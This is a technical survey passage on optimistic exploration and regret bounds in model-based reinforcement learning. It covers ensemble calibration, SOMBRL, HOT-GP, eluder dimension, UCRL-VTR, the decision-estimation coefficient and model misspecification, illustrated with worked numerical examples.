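*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested the five-member ensemble of RWM-U, a learned simulator for a four-legged robot. RWM-U subtracts the spread of the ensemble's predictions from the reward so that a policy trained in the simulator avoids uncertain situations. The test used 20 separate 400-step stretches from ten recorded 20-second episodes.

The spread tended to be larger where the error was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 predicted steps. But only 4.6% of the errors were within one standard deviation, compared with the 68% expected from calibrated normal error bars. If the errors were normally distributed, the bars would have to be about 17 times wider to cover 68% of them.

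Part of the problem is that the simulator feeds the average prediction back to all five members after each step, so their differences can't build up. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%. The members also share most of their network, which limits how they can disagree. Even when predicting only one step ahead, every ensemble in the study had larger errors than its spread implied. This matters for H-UCRL because it relies on one-step error bars.

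RWM-U's designers do not claim that the spread is calibrated, and a good ranking may be enough for a penalty whose weight they can adjust. A regret proof also needs the error bars to be the right size. The released files don't record which data the ensemble was trained on, so some of these errors may be on training data. The study covered one robot with one gait and did not train a policy.

Ensemble disagreement may rank a model's errors well near the training data but less well further away. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) found this pattern in DreamerV3, an agent that learns a policy from its own model's predictions. Adjusting the disagreement score for distance from the training data made the ranking worse in both tests on new groups of data.

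### What recalibration can fix

The simplest fix is to multiply all the error bars by a constant. Singh chose a factor for each prediction length using nine episodes and tested it on the tenth. This corrected the proportion of errors within one standard deviation, but not the proportion within two. The remaining large errors are a problem for regret proofs, which require the bars to contain the error everywhere.

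Conformal prediction does not assume that errors are normally distributed. It takes a separate set of calibration data, divides each prediction's error by its spread, and uses a high quantile of these ratios as the multiplier for the spread. With 99 calibration points, the 90th smallest ratio gives error bars that cover a new point with at least 90% probability. This guarantee requires the calibration and test points to be exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their joint distribution. *Conformalized Quantum DeepONet Ensembles* (2026), which applies a version of this method to models of physical systems, notes that its guarantee does not cover all predictions at once.

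A planner breaks exchangeability because it seeks out particular states, often ones with little data. In the ramp example, doubling the error bars might be enough for calibration data from gentle ramps, but the shortcut needs a factor of 79. Applying that factor everywhere would give a gentle ramp with the same spread a half-width of 0.5, even if the prediction for that ramp were accurate. The robot would have to drive up a steep ramp to learn that steep ramps need a different factor.

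### Using one network per episode

Curi and colleagues suggested that posterior sampling explored poorly in their tests because no single network made favourable predictions along the whole route. To see how this can happen, suppose a route takes ten steps and each of five networks has an independent 50% chance of making a favourable prediction at each step.

A given network has a 1/1,024 chance of being favourable at all ten steps, and the chance that at least one of the five is favourable at all ten is 0.5%. An optimistic planner that can switch networks at every step needs only one favourable network at each step, and the chance of this is 73%.

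Exact posterior sampling draws a new model before every episode, so in this example it would draw one that favours the route after about a thousand episodes. If all five networks in an ensemble predict that the route is poor, the agent won't try it unless further training changes their predictions. Real networks' errors are not independent, so the difference between the two methods may be smaller in practice. Combining the best one-step predictions can also overrate a route, as in the earlier example with a hundred rooms.

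### How many members ensemble sampling needs

Ensemble sampling has regret bounds for linear bandits, where each action is a vector and its average reward is a linear function of d unknown parameters. Each member of the ensemble starts from its own random vector and fits its parameters to the same data, with its own random noise added to every reward. In each round, the agent picks a member at random and takes the action that member predicts will have the highest average reward.

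*Ensemble Sampling* (2017) introduced the method and conjectured that the number of members needs to grow only with d ln d, not with the number of actions. Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling*, report that the 2017 paper's regret proof is incorrect. *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* (2022) proved a Bayesian bound that matches exact posterior sampling only if the number of members grows in proportion to T. *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (2023) reduced this growth to ln T and bounded worst-case regret, and the 2026 paper then improved the regret rate.

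Hwang and Oh (2026), in *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles*, reduce the ensemble size further by giving every member new random noise whenever the amount of data in some direction has more than doubled, much as UCRL2 replans when a count doubles. Their algorithm keeps all the earlier data. The table gives the ensemble sizes for d = 10, A = 100 actions and a million rounds, without constants or terms for the error probability.

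| Analysis | Members needed | Example | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* | AT/d | 10 million | √(dT), Bayesian |
| *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* | d ln T | 138 | d^(5/2)√T |
| Janz and colleagues | d ln T | 138 | d^(3/2)√T |
| Hwang and Oh | d ln d + d ln ln T | 49 | d^(3/2)√T |

The constants are large. The theorem by Janz and colleagues requires at least 2,000·d·ln(T/δ) ensemble members, which is about 368,000 in this example with δ = 0.01.

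The number of ensemble members provably can't be much smaller than d, the number of parameters. If the ensemble has at most d/2 members and the agent can choose any vector of length up to 1 as its action, there is an environment where, with probability at least one half, the agent's total reward falls short of the best possible total by at least a quarter, however long it runs. This happens because the agent only takes actions that are combinations of the members' random starting vectors. With five members and ten parameters, it can explore at most five of the ten independent directions, and it learns nothing about the others.

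None of these theorems covers an MDP or a neural network. The lower bound shows that an ensemble that is too small can cause linear regret even in a simple problem where the model class contains the true model, but it doesn't prove that five networks are too few for a robot.

### SOMBRL: uncertainty as a bonus

Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, avoid searching for a favourable model. Their agent plans with the average prediction and adds uncertainty to the reward:

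$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(r(s_h,a_h)+\lambda\,\|\sigma(s_h,a_h)\|\Big),\qquad s_{h+1}=\mu(s_h,a_h)+\text{noise}$$

SOMBRL needs no imagined controls. For a simulated humanoid with 67 state dimensions and 21 action dimensions, it plans with 21 controls, while H-UCRL would have to plan with 88.

The main regret theorem assumes a Gaussian process model, true dynamics with a bounded norm, and Gaussian noise. If rewards and σ are at most 1, the proof sets

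$$\lambda=\frac{H(1+\sqrt p)\,\beta}{\nu}$$

where p is the number of state dimensions and ν is the noise level. As in Kakade and colleagues' proof, the noise limits how much reward a one-step error can cost. With this λ, the bonus is at least as large as the possible loss from model errors. Every policy's planned value, including the bonus, is then at least its true value, so the plan is optimistic. The gap is at most (2λ + λ²) times the uncertainty the agent expects to meet in the real environment. Adding up the gaps gives regret of order

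$$H^3\gamma^{3/2}\sqrt K$$

where γ is the maximum information gain. H-UCRL's bound is exponential in H, but this one is polynomial. It is still very loose. For ten steps, two state dimensions, one action dimension and a squared exponential kernel, it falls below the trivial bound only after about 3 × 10²⁵ episodes, ignoring constants.

The version for sub-Gaussian noise still has a factor exponential in H. Its regret bound contains λ², and λ contains a Lipschitz constant raised to the power H − 1. If the constant is 2 and H is 10, this contributes a factor of about 262,000.

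The theoretical λ is also too large to be practical. With H = 10, p = 2, β = 4 and ν = 0.1, it is about 970, so a σ of 0.01 at a single step adds a bonus of 9.7, close to the maximum reward for a whole episode. In the experiments with ensembles, Sukhija and colleagues tune λ automatically, raising it when the current policy encounters less uncertainty than a slowly updated copy of that policy.

The proof can be extended to other calibrated models, so the guarantee holds for neural networks only if their error bars are calibrated and λ is large enough. The experiments don't show that either condition holds. If the networks share a bias, the bonus is close to zero where the agent most needs to explore.

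In experiments, SOMBRL helped most when rewards were rare or actions were penalized. With Gaussian processes, it outperformed H-UCRL on a pendulum and a car that must build up speed to climb a hill, using about a third of the computing time. With ensembles, it solved versions of the hill-climbing task and a pole-balancing task with rare rewards, where greedy planning failed. From camera images, it did about as well as DREAMER on most tasks and better on a few, but learned more slowly on two others. These results are medians over five runs.

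Sukhija and colleagues also taught a real remote-controlled car to park by drifting in 20 episodes. The greedy version succeeded in only one of five attempts. In the other four, it learned to stay at the start. Both versions used a neural-network model that already included knowledge from a simple physics simulator.

### Optimistic Thompson sampling: linking rewards and states

H-UCRL uses a known reward function to look for favourable next states. If the agent also has to learn the reward, its uncertainty about the reward may be linked to its uncertainty about the next state. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (Bayrooti, Ek and Prorok, 2024) therefore models both with one Gaussian process, whose mean prediction comes from a neural network.

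The HOT-GP algorithm first draws a reward from the upper part of its predicted distribution, then computes the expected next state given that reward. Suppose the predicted reward is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the predicted position is 2.0 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1, and their correlation is 0.8. If the agent draws a reward of 0.7, the expected position becomes 2.08 metres. With no correlation, it would stay at 2.0, so the optimism would not affect the predicted movement.

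A threshold sets how optimistic the draw is. Bayrooti and colleagues begin by excluding the lowest 10% of rewards, and raise the cutoff to 30%, 50% or 70% as the model improves. For a normal distribution, a 10% cutoff raises the average draw by 0.2 standard deviations, and a 70% cutoff raises it by 1.2. Both shifts are mild compared with the β of about 4 in the earlier Gaussian process example.

Experiments compared HOT-GP with methods including MBPO, which uses an ensemble, and a version of MBPO that draws optimistic rewards without linking them to states. HOT-GP learned much faster than both when a robot arm received a reward only near its target. In a simple maze, greedy planning did as well as HOT-GP, but in a harder one the most optimistic version of HOT-GP did best. HOT-GP also outperformed H-UCRL on a task where a robot had to visit valuable areas, even when H-UCRL knew the true reward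 function. Removing the correlation between states and rewards made HOT-GP worse on this task. Planning five steps ahead instead of one also made it worse, because model errors built up.

The regret bounds for exact posterior sampling don't apply to HOT-GP because they require the sampled model to have the same distribution as the true one, and selecting high rewards changes the sampled model's distribution. HOT-GP also draws a new reward at every step instead of keeping one model for the episode. Bayrooti and colleagues give no separate regret bound, so the evidence for the method is experimental even if the neural network's errors are ignored.

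### Optimistic World Models: biasing the model itself

*Optimistic World Models* uses no error bars at all. It adapts Kumar and Becker's remedy for pessimistic models, which after t observations chooses the model p that maximizes

$$t\,\alpha(t)\,J^*(p)+\sum_{i=1}^{t}\ln p(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i)$$

The sum measures how well the model fits the data, and J* is the reward the model's best policy would earn. Here the agent may choose any model but is penalized for a poor fit, whereas a confidence set would exclude models that fit the data too poorly.

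In the earlier example, one route had succeeded once in five tries, and a known route was worth 0.5. Under this rule, the agent tries the first route again once tα(t) reaches about 13.3, because the possible gain then outweighs the poorer fit to the data. This happens at about episode 177 if α(t) is 1/√t, and at about episode 1,330 if α is always 0.01.

Regret can grow linearly if α is constant. If the route's true value is 0.2 and its sample average stays there, the agent with α = 0.01 returns to it about once every 265 episodes forever. Kumar and Becker's convergence result therefore requires α(t) to tend to zero while tα(t) grows without limit.

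The neural-network version trains the model to fit real data and nudges its predicted transitions towards those that lead to higher rewards. This could help when an ensemble's members share a bias, because the nudge does not depend on disagreement between them. But the network may use the same weights for gentle and steep ramps, so data from gentle ramps could hold down its predictions for steep ones.

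The main experiments use a constant α of 0.0001, which does not meet the condition for convergence. The paper leaves the convergence of the neural-network version to future work, so no part of the guarantee for small MDPs has yet been shown to hold for that version.

The optimistic version of DreamerV3 did better on some control tasks with rare rewards. Across 26 Atari games, it raised the average score from 97% to 153% of the human level, where 0% is random play, but Krull and Up N Down account for almost all of this gain. In Krull, the mean score doubled but the median fell from 8,955 to 7,215, so a few very high scores produced the improvement. In Up N Down, the median more than tripled. A second optimistic agent, built on a different world model, STORM, improved only from 76% to 81%.

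## How large a class of models can be learned this way?

Bounds in terms of S and A are not useful for a robot that navigates by camera, because even a picture of 10 × 10 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible values. With two actions and ten steps per episode, a regret bound of √(HSAT) exceeds the trivial bound T until T reaches about 2.5 × 10³¹ steps.

For a system like a robot arm, counting visits doesn't help, so the agent needs a class of candidate models that can generalize, such as the functions a Gaussian process allows. General theorems start from an arbitrary class and impose two conditions instead of relying on the numbers of states and actions, S and A. The class must contain the true environment, which is called realizability, and its complexity must be limited. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018) note in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* that theorems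 can relax realizability but can't drop it altogether, because some classes would then require exponentially many episodes.

The number of models in the class is a poor measure of this complexity. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one model among a million, but the agent can only get information by acting, and each action may reveal very little.

### The eluder dimension

Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, measure how much the answers at some inputs reveal about the answer at another. An input could be an action, or a state and action together. They call an input x ε-independent of earlier inputs x₁, …, xₙ if the class contains two functions f and f′ with

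$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-f'(x_i)\big)^2}\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{but}\qquad f(x)-f'(x)>\varepsilon$$

An input x is independent of the inputs the agent has already seen if two functions in the class nearly agree on those inputs but disagree about x, so x can still surprise the agent. The ε-eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every input is independent of the ones before it, with independence measured at one fixed scale of at least ε throughout the sequence. The name refers to an imaginary opponent who picks the inputs to keep the agent ignorant for as long as possible.

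In a linear class, each function is a weighted sum of d features of the input, with unknown weights. If two such functions agree exactly on d inputs with linearly independent feature vectors, they agree everywhere, so at ε = 0 the opponent can produce at most d surprises.

Allowing approximate agreement adds a logarithmic factor to the eluder dimension. With a single unknown slope between −1 and 1 and inputs between 0 and 1, the opponent starts with tiny inputs, where even very different slopes give almost the same answer, and then moves to larger ones. The square of each new input must exceed the sum of the squares of all earlier ones, so that sum at least doubles every time. Because inputs cannot exceed 1, the opponent soon has none left to choose. The eluder dimension is 17 for ε = 0.01 and 23 for ε = 0.001. For d weights it is of order d ln(1/ε), and *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*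 (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) gives a lower bound of the same order.

Now suppose exactly one of n doors leads to a shortcut. Each function in the class gives 1 for one door and 0 for the others. Opening a wrong door rules out only that door, so almost every door can be a surprise and the eluder dimension is about n. With 1,000 equally likely doors, any agent opens about 500 wrong ones on average before it finds the shortcut. If the input is a real number between 0 and 1 and only one value gives 1, no agent ever finds it.

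Prediction alone would be easy here, because an agent that sees random doors and always predicts "no shortcut" is wrong one time in a thousand. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a standard measure of how hard a class is to learn from random examples, is only 1 for this class. We therefore can't use measures designed for prediction to determine how long exploration takes.

A class of models can have a small eluder dimension even if it can't be written as a linear class with few features. Li and colleagues consider a row of d switches and a lamp that depends on whether an even or odd number of certain switches are on. The agent doesn't know which switches count. The eluder dimension of this class is at most d, but representing it as a linear function of features, even with an increasing function applied to the output, requires at least 2^(d/2) − 1 features, which is 1,023 for 20 switches.

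### Counting the surprises

Russo and Van Roy's agent fits the function f̂ with the smallest squared error on its data. Its confidence set contains every function whose squared differences from f̂, summed over the past inputs, come to at most β. The width of the set at an input is the highest prediction in the set minus the lowest. If d is the ε-eluder dimension, they prove that

$$\text{number of steps with width above }\varepsilon\text{ at the chosen input}\;\le\;\Big(\frac{4\beta}{\varepsilon^2}+1\Big)\,d$$

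The lemma holds however the agent chooses its inputs. Suppose the width at the chosen input exceeds ε, so that two functions in the set differ there by more than ε. If a group of earlier inputs determines the value at this input to within ε, the two functions' squared differences over that group must sum to more than ε². But both functions are close to f̂, so their squared differences over all past inputs sum to at most 4β. Fewer than 4β/ε² disjoint groups can therefore determine the value at this input to within ε.

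For the lower bound, we go through the τ surprising inputs in order and add each one to a group that doesn't yet determine it. No group can hold more than d inputs, so if τ is large, the groups fill up and some input must depend on at least τ/d − 1 of them at once. Combining this with the upper bound gives the lemma.

Without noise, β can be zero and the agent meets at most d surprises, but with noise it may have to repeat each one many times. For rewards between 0 and 1, a class of 1,000 functions and δ = 0.05, β is about 20. At ε = 0.1, the lemma's bound for a class of this size is about 158,000 surprises if the eluder dimension is 20 and 7.9 million if it is 1,000, which is roughly its value for the doors.

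If the set contains the true function, an optimistic agent's gap is at most the set's width at the input it chooses. Summing these widths, as in the UCRL2 proof, gives regret of order √(dβT). The same bound holds for the Bayesian regret of posterior sampling.

Familiar results are special cases. A finite MDP has SA state-action pairs, so any class of functions on them has an eluder dimension of at most SA. For functions built from a kernel, Li and colleagues cite a proof that the eluder dimension is equivalent to the information gain in the Gaussian process bounds.

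### UCRL-VTR: fitting values instead of states

A model of camera images would have to predict every pixel, including many that don't matter for the task. Ayoub, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression*, avoid this by judging each model only on how well it predicts the value of the next state. Their algorithm, UCRL-VTR, chooses the model P in the class that minimizes

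$$\sum_{i}\Big(\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s_i,a_i)\,V_i(s')-V_i(s_i')\Big)^2$$

Here s′ᵢ is the state that actually followed, and Vᵢ is the agent's estimate, at the time, of each next state's value. Suppose a robot drifts to the left of a corridor 90% of the time and to the right 10%, while a model gives even odds. If both sides are worth 6, the model still predicts the correct value, so its wrong probabilities carry no penalty.

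The confidence set contains the models whose value predictions on past data are close to those of the best-fitting model. Before each episode, the agent plans optimistically over this set. Ayoub and colleagues acknowledge that this planning is intractable in general.

The value estimates are themselves wrong at first, so the agent fits its model to a moving and imperfect target. This does no lasting harm, because the loss in the UCRL2 proof also depends on the transition error only through the value of the next state. For a realizable class with known rewards, the regret is of order

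$$\sqrt{H^3\,d_E\,d_K\,K}$$

up to logarithms, and neither S nor A appears. d_E is the eluder dimension of the value predictions that the class can make. d_K measures the size of the class. It is roughly the logarithm of the number of models needed to approximate every model in it, divided by the logarithm of the precision.

If the true dynamics are a weighted mixture of d known simulators, both dimensions are about d and the regret is of order d√(H³K). With five simulators and ten steps, this falls below the trivial bound after about 250 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The constants matter a great deal, however. With 1,000 candidate models, an eluder dimension of 20, ten steps and δ = 0.05, the full theorem's bound falls below the trivial one after about 65,000 episodes. If the eluder dimension is 1,000 instead, this takes about 3 million episodes.

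Ayoub and colleagues tested UCRL-VTR on RiverSwim with three to five states. Over 100,000 episodes, it had much lower regret than an optimistic agent that fitted next-state frequencies. That agent had barely learned a good policy by the end. An agent that fitted values without optimism also did poorly, even though they tuned its rate of random exploration for each environment. UCRL-VTR's model also predicted next states well in RiverSwim, but they regard this as an accident of that environment.

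MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, also trains its model to predict values, and it played very well without optimistic exploration, so some environments evidently don't require it.

Wu, He and Gu (2023), in *Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension*, strengthen the result to a uniform-PAC bound. The number of episodes with a gap above ε is at most of order

$$\frac{H^3\,d_E\,d_K}{\varepsilon^2}$$

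up to logarithms, with d_E measured at a scale of ε/8H. Their algorithm sorts the data into levels by how uncertain the agent was when it collected them, with the width roughly halving from one level to the next. Each level has its own confidence set, and the optimistic model must lie in all of them. A version of the counting lemma caps the number of data points in each level, so the error bars in a level never have to widen with the total number of episodes. The resulting regret bound matches UCRL-VTR's up to logarithms.

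### Classes that fit the environment

The eluder dimension depends only on the model class, so it can be large because of inputs that the environment never presents. Sun and colleagues use a measure that also depends on where the agent can go. For two candidate models, M and M′, the agent follows the best policy for M up to step h, takes the action that is best under M′, and compares the reward and next state with the predictions of M′. The average discrepancy is the misfit of M′ as witnessed by M. A wrong model can be indistinguishable from the true one until some policy takes the agent to a state where the wrong model's predictions fail.

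The misfits form a table with a row for each M and a column for each M′. The witness rank is roughly the rank of this table, which is the smallest number of rows that can be added and scaled to give all the others. If it is small, a few well-chosen policies are enough to detect every wrong model. It is small for finite MDPs, for MDPs whose transition matrix has low rank, and for factored MDPs, where the state consists of many variables and each depends on only a few others.

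With 20 on/off variables that each depend on two others, a factored model needs 160 numbers per action and step. If each variable could depend on all 20, the model would need about 42 million. Sun and colleagues show that this kind of structure can give model-based agents a decisive advantage. They construct a family of at most 2^H factored MDPs in which a model-based agent finds a near-optimal policy in a number of episodes polynomial in H. Model-free agents, as they define them, never predict the next state and access each state only through a given class of value functions and policies. Any such agent that uses far fewer than 2^H episodes has, on some MDP in the family, at least a one in three chance of ending with a policy that loses more than half the maximum reward. This comparison assumes that the model class contains the true model, which can be a much stronger assumption than having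 the right value function. A richer class of value functions could also allow a model-free agent to avoid this lower bound on episodes.

All these results assume that the agent sees the full state. A robot whose camera can't distinguish two identical corridors has to infer where it is from its history. *Optimistic MLE* (Liu, 2022) covers many such problems with one simple rule. The agent keeps every model that makes the observed history nearly as likely as the best-fitting model does, then plans for the most favourable one. The analysis needs a condition that, like a small eluder dimension, stops a model that has predicted well under earlier policies from repeatedly failing under new ones. This condition holds for finite and factored MDPs, problems with low witness rank, and many partially observable problems in which the observations reveal enough about the hidden state. For these classes,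 the number of samples needed is polynomial.

Both results concern finding a near-optimal policy.

### Neural networks and the case against optimism

One artificial neuron is enough to make the eluder dimension explode. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. For d inputs and weights of total size at most R, Li and colleagues prove that the eluder dimension is at least

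$$\Big(\frac{R}{4\varepsilon}\Big)^{d/2}$$

With 20 inputs, R = 1 and ε = 0.025, that is ten billion. The neuron can be positive only near one direction and zero elsewhere. High-dimensional space has exponentially many well-separated directions, so the class includes the doors problem with an enormous number of doors.

Dong, Yang and Ma (2021) independently prove a similar bound in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*. They also show that if the reward comes from one ReLU neuron, any algorithm, optimistic or not, needs a number of samples exponential in d to find the best action in the worst case, even without noise. In one of their examples, the reward is positive for directions whose cosine with the hidden one exceeds 0.9 and zero for all others. In 20 dimensions, a random direction has about a one in 70 million chance of having a positive reward.

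Optimism can also make an easy problem hard. Suppose a robot has to move a stuck box and can push with a force from 1 to 1,000. The box moves if the force reaches an unknown threshold. Moving it gives a reward of 1, and each unit of force reduces the reward by 0.0001. An optimistic agent tries the smallest force that might still work, so it pushes with 1, then 2, then 3. If the threshold is 700, it fails 699 times and its regret is about 670. The robot could find the threshold in at most ten tries by halving the range each time. The eluder dimension of this class is about 1,000, which is close to the number of tries the optimistic agent can need but far more than the problem requires.

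Dong and colleagues prove a similar result for networks. In their example, the true reward is linear in the action, but the agent's class contains two-layer networks, which can add a narrow bump of extra reward in any direction. The optimistic agent keeps searching for this bump, and each failed attempt rules out only an exponentially small share of the possible directions. It therefore needs exponentially many samples, even with the tightest possible confidence set.

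This is a weaker objection to optimism than the box, because any agent must look for the bump to be sure of finding the best action. Dong and colleagues therefore give up that aim and compare the agent with an approximate local maximum, an action or policy that no small change would improve much. Their algorithm, ViOlin, is greedy, but it trains the model to predict the reward's slope and curvature as well as the reward. If the last action wasn't near a local maximum, the true slope or curvature shows a way to improve. An accurate model shows it too, so the greedy choice gets more reward than the last action did.

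For two-layer networks, the regret against a local maximum after T steps is of order T^(3/4)/ε², where ε sets how precise the local maximum must be. The bound depends on how hard the class is to learn by prediction, and for these networks that difficulty grows only polynomially with their size. For a fixed ε, halving the average regret at this rate takes 16 times as many steps.

The guarantee requires deterministic rewards and dynamics, because ViOlin estimates slopes by comparing the rewards of almost identical actions. Dong and colleagues show that with ordinary noise, even finding a local maximum can take a number of samples proportional to the dimension of the action. The theorem also assumes realizability, smooth rewards and, for reinforcement learning, randomized policies.

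The value of a local guarantee depends on the task. In the pendulum task where Curi and colleagues' greedy planner often failed, hanging still may well be a local maximum, and a policy that leaves the pendulum there would then satisfy ViOlin's guarantee. Dong and colleagues cite experience that optimism over neural networks produces hugely inflated predictions. H-UCRL limits this inflation by basing its optimism on how much the models in its ensemble disagree, which allows far less optimism than the full class of networks would.

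Optimism may increase regret even in linear problems. In *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026) study MDPs whose transition probabilities are linear in d known features. Let g be the smallest positive loss from a single suboptimal action. They prove that a broad class of optimistic algorithms, whose uncertainty bonuses stay active throughout learning, can have expected regret of order d²H³/g. The best lower bound for all algorithms is of order dH³ ln(K)/g, which is smaller by a factor of d, ignoring logarithms. No known algorithm achieves this bound, so the difference may come from optimism or from a lower bound that is too weak.

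They also prove an upper bound of order d²H³/g + d⁶H⁵ for one of these algorithms, LSVI-UCB++, which estimates values directly instead of learning a model. For 20 features and ten steps, the second term is larger unless g is below about one in 16 million.

### Weighing loss against information

*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* replaces optimism with an explicit trade-off. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) defines the decision-estimation coefficient, which for a reference model M̄, the agent's current estimate, is

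$$\text{dec}_\gamma=\min_{p}\;\max_{M}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p}\Big[V_M^{*}-V_M^{\pi}-\gamma\,D^2\big(M(\pi),\bar M(\pi)\big)\Big]$$

The agent chooses a probability distribution p over policies, and an opponent then chooses the true model M from the class. V*_M − V^π_M is the gap of policy π under M. D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of the agent's observations under M and M̄. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they don't overlap. The coefficient is small if the agent can choose policies that either lose little or quickly reveal that its estimate is wrong. The weight γ sets how much loss the agent accepts for information.

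For n doors and an estimate that none of them leads anywhere, the best choice is a random door. It finds the shortcut with probability 1/n, so the coefficient is

$$1-\frac1n-\frac{2\gamma}{n}$$

With 1,000 doors and γ = 100, that is about 0.8, close to the maximum loss. It reaches zero only when γ is about 500. For the box, the coefficient is at most 0.1 for every γ, because pushing with full force never loses more than 0.1. The eluder dimension is about 1,000 in both cases.

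The matching algorithm, Estimation-to-Decisions (E2D), takes its estimate M̄ from any method of supervised learning and then draws a policy from the minimizing distribution. Its regret over K episodes is at most of order

$$K\cdot\text{dec}_\gamma+\gamma\cdot\text{Est}$$

with the coefficient taken at the worst reference model. Est is the total estimation error, which is at most about the logarithm of the number of models in a finite class. A larger γ lowers the first term and raises the second. In an ordinary bandit problem with A options, the coefficient is of order A/γ, and the best γ gives regret of order √(AK·Est).

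The coefficient also gives a lower bound on the regret of every algorithm, and *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* uses it to recover essentially all earlier hardness results for reinforcement learning. Foster and Rakhlin stress that the same quantity measures how hard a problem is and determines how much the agent should explore. In supervised learning, by contrast, roughly one algorithm works for every class.

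The upper and lower bounds on regret still don't match. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) narrows the gap, but its upper bound contains an estimation term that the lower bound lacks. The decision-estimation coefficient alone therefore doesn't determine the best achievable regret for a class that is easy to explore but hard to estimate.

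## What happens if no model in the class is right?

The bounds for large model classes require the class to contain the true environment. If a delivery robot's models all leave out wet floors and worn tyres, none of them is right. More data reduces random error but not the error caused by the missing model, and the regret bound gains a term proportional to the number of episodes.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, measure this built-in error, called misspecification, for MDPs that are approximately linear in d known features φ of the state and action. An MDP has misspecification of at most ζ if some weights μ and θ satisfy

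$$\big\|P(\cdot\mid s,a)-\phi(s,a)^{\top}\mu(\cdot)\big\|_{TV}\le\zeta,\qquad \big|r(s,a)-\phi(s,a)^{\top}\theta\big|\le\zeta$$

for every state and action. The first condition limits the total variation distance, so with ζ = 0.001 the nearest linear model is wrong by at most one in a thousand about the probability of any event at the next step.

### How a small error becomes a permanent loss

The error adds up over an episode. With ten steps and ζ = 0.001, the nearest linear model can be off by 0.001 on the first reward and by 0.001 on where the agent goes next. Since the agent can still earn up to 9 after the first step, the second error changes the expected future reward by up to 0.009. The first step contributes up to 0.01 in all, the second up to 0.009 and so on, for a total of up to 0.055. For an episode of H steps, the total is up to H(H + 1)ζ/2, so doubling the episode length roughly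 quadruples it.

An agent that knew the nearest linear model and planned with it would lose at most twice 0.055, or 0.11, per episode. A learning agent can do much worse, because it has to estimate the weights from data that no weights fit exactly.

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, show how this makes LinUCB fail. LinUCB is a standard optimistic algorithm that fits the weights by least squares and adds an error bar. In a version of their example, a robot earns 0.5 per kilogram for parcels of type A and loses 0.5 per kilogram for type B. Small parcels deviate slightly from this rule. A 0.1-kilogram parcel earns 0.1 less than predicted if it is type A, and 0.1 more if it is type B. The type A parcel therefore earns −0.05 and the type B parcel earns 0.05, so weights fitted to these small parcels have the wrong signs.

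For the first half of the run, the robot has to deliver small parcels, the same number of each type. In the second half, it can accept or refuse large orders of 2 kilograms of A and 1 kilogram of B. Each order is worth 0.5, but the fitted weights give an estimate of about −0.5. The table shows the robot's estimate and error bar when the first large order arrives.

| Rounds in the whole run | Estimate | Half-width of error bar | Top of error bar | Choice |
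|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −0.48 | 3.05 | 2.57 | accept |
| 100,000 | −0.50 | 1.08 | 0.59 | accept |
| 1,000,000 | −0.50 | 0.37 | −0.13 | refuse |

In the longest run, the robot refuses all 500,000 orders and loses 250,000. Refusing an order produces no data about it, so nothing corrects the weights. The error bar allowed for random noise but not for the error in the model class. As data accumulated, the confidence set shrank around the wrong weights until it excluded all weights that would have led the robot to accept.

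Lattimore and colleagues fix LinUCB by adding to its error bar the largest amount that errors of size ζ could have shifted the estimate. In the example, this adds about 3.0, so the robot accepts the order and learns the order's true value.

The wider bar has a lasting cost, which Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020) explain in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*. After k episodes, the correction is ζ√k times the uncertainty about the chosen features. For the features an agent actually chooses, that uncertainty shrinks on average like √(d/k). The product is

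$$\zeta\sqrt{k}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}=\zeta\sqrt{d}$$

which does not depend on k. The agent may therefore go on choosing options that it overrates by about this much, in every episode.

### The regret bound

Li and Yang (2023), in *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, build a confidence set with one allowance for chance and another for misspecification. For approximately linear MDPs, they prove regret of order

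$$d\,K H^2\zeta+\sqrt{d^3KH^4}$$

up to logarithms. Jin and colleagues had proved a bound of the same form under a stricter assumption about the errors. With ten features, ten steps and ζ = 0.001, the first term allows a loss of about 1 per episode, out of a possible 10, however long the agent runs. The second term allows a loss of 3.2 per episode over a million episodes, 1 over ten million and 0.1 over a billion. If ζ is 0.01, the first term alone reaches 10 per episode and the bound guarantees nothing. These figures leave out constants.

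That algorithm estimates values directly. Li and Yang also adapt UCRL-VTR, which fits models to the value of the next state. If the best model in the class mispredicts that value by at most x, on average over the states any policy visits, the permanent term is of order √d_E·KHx, where d_E is the eluder dimension. With d_E = 10 and x = 0.01, the loss is about 0.32 per episode.

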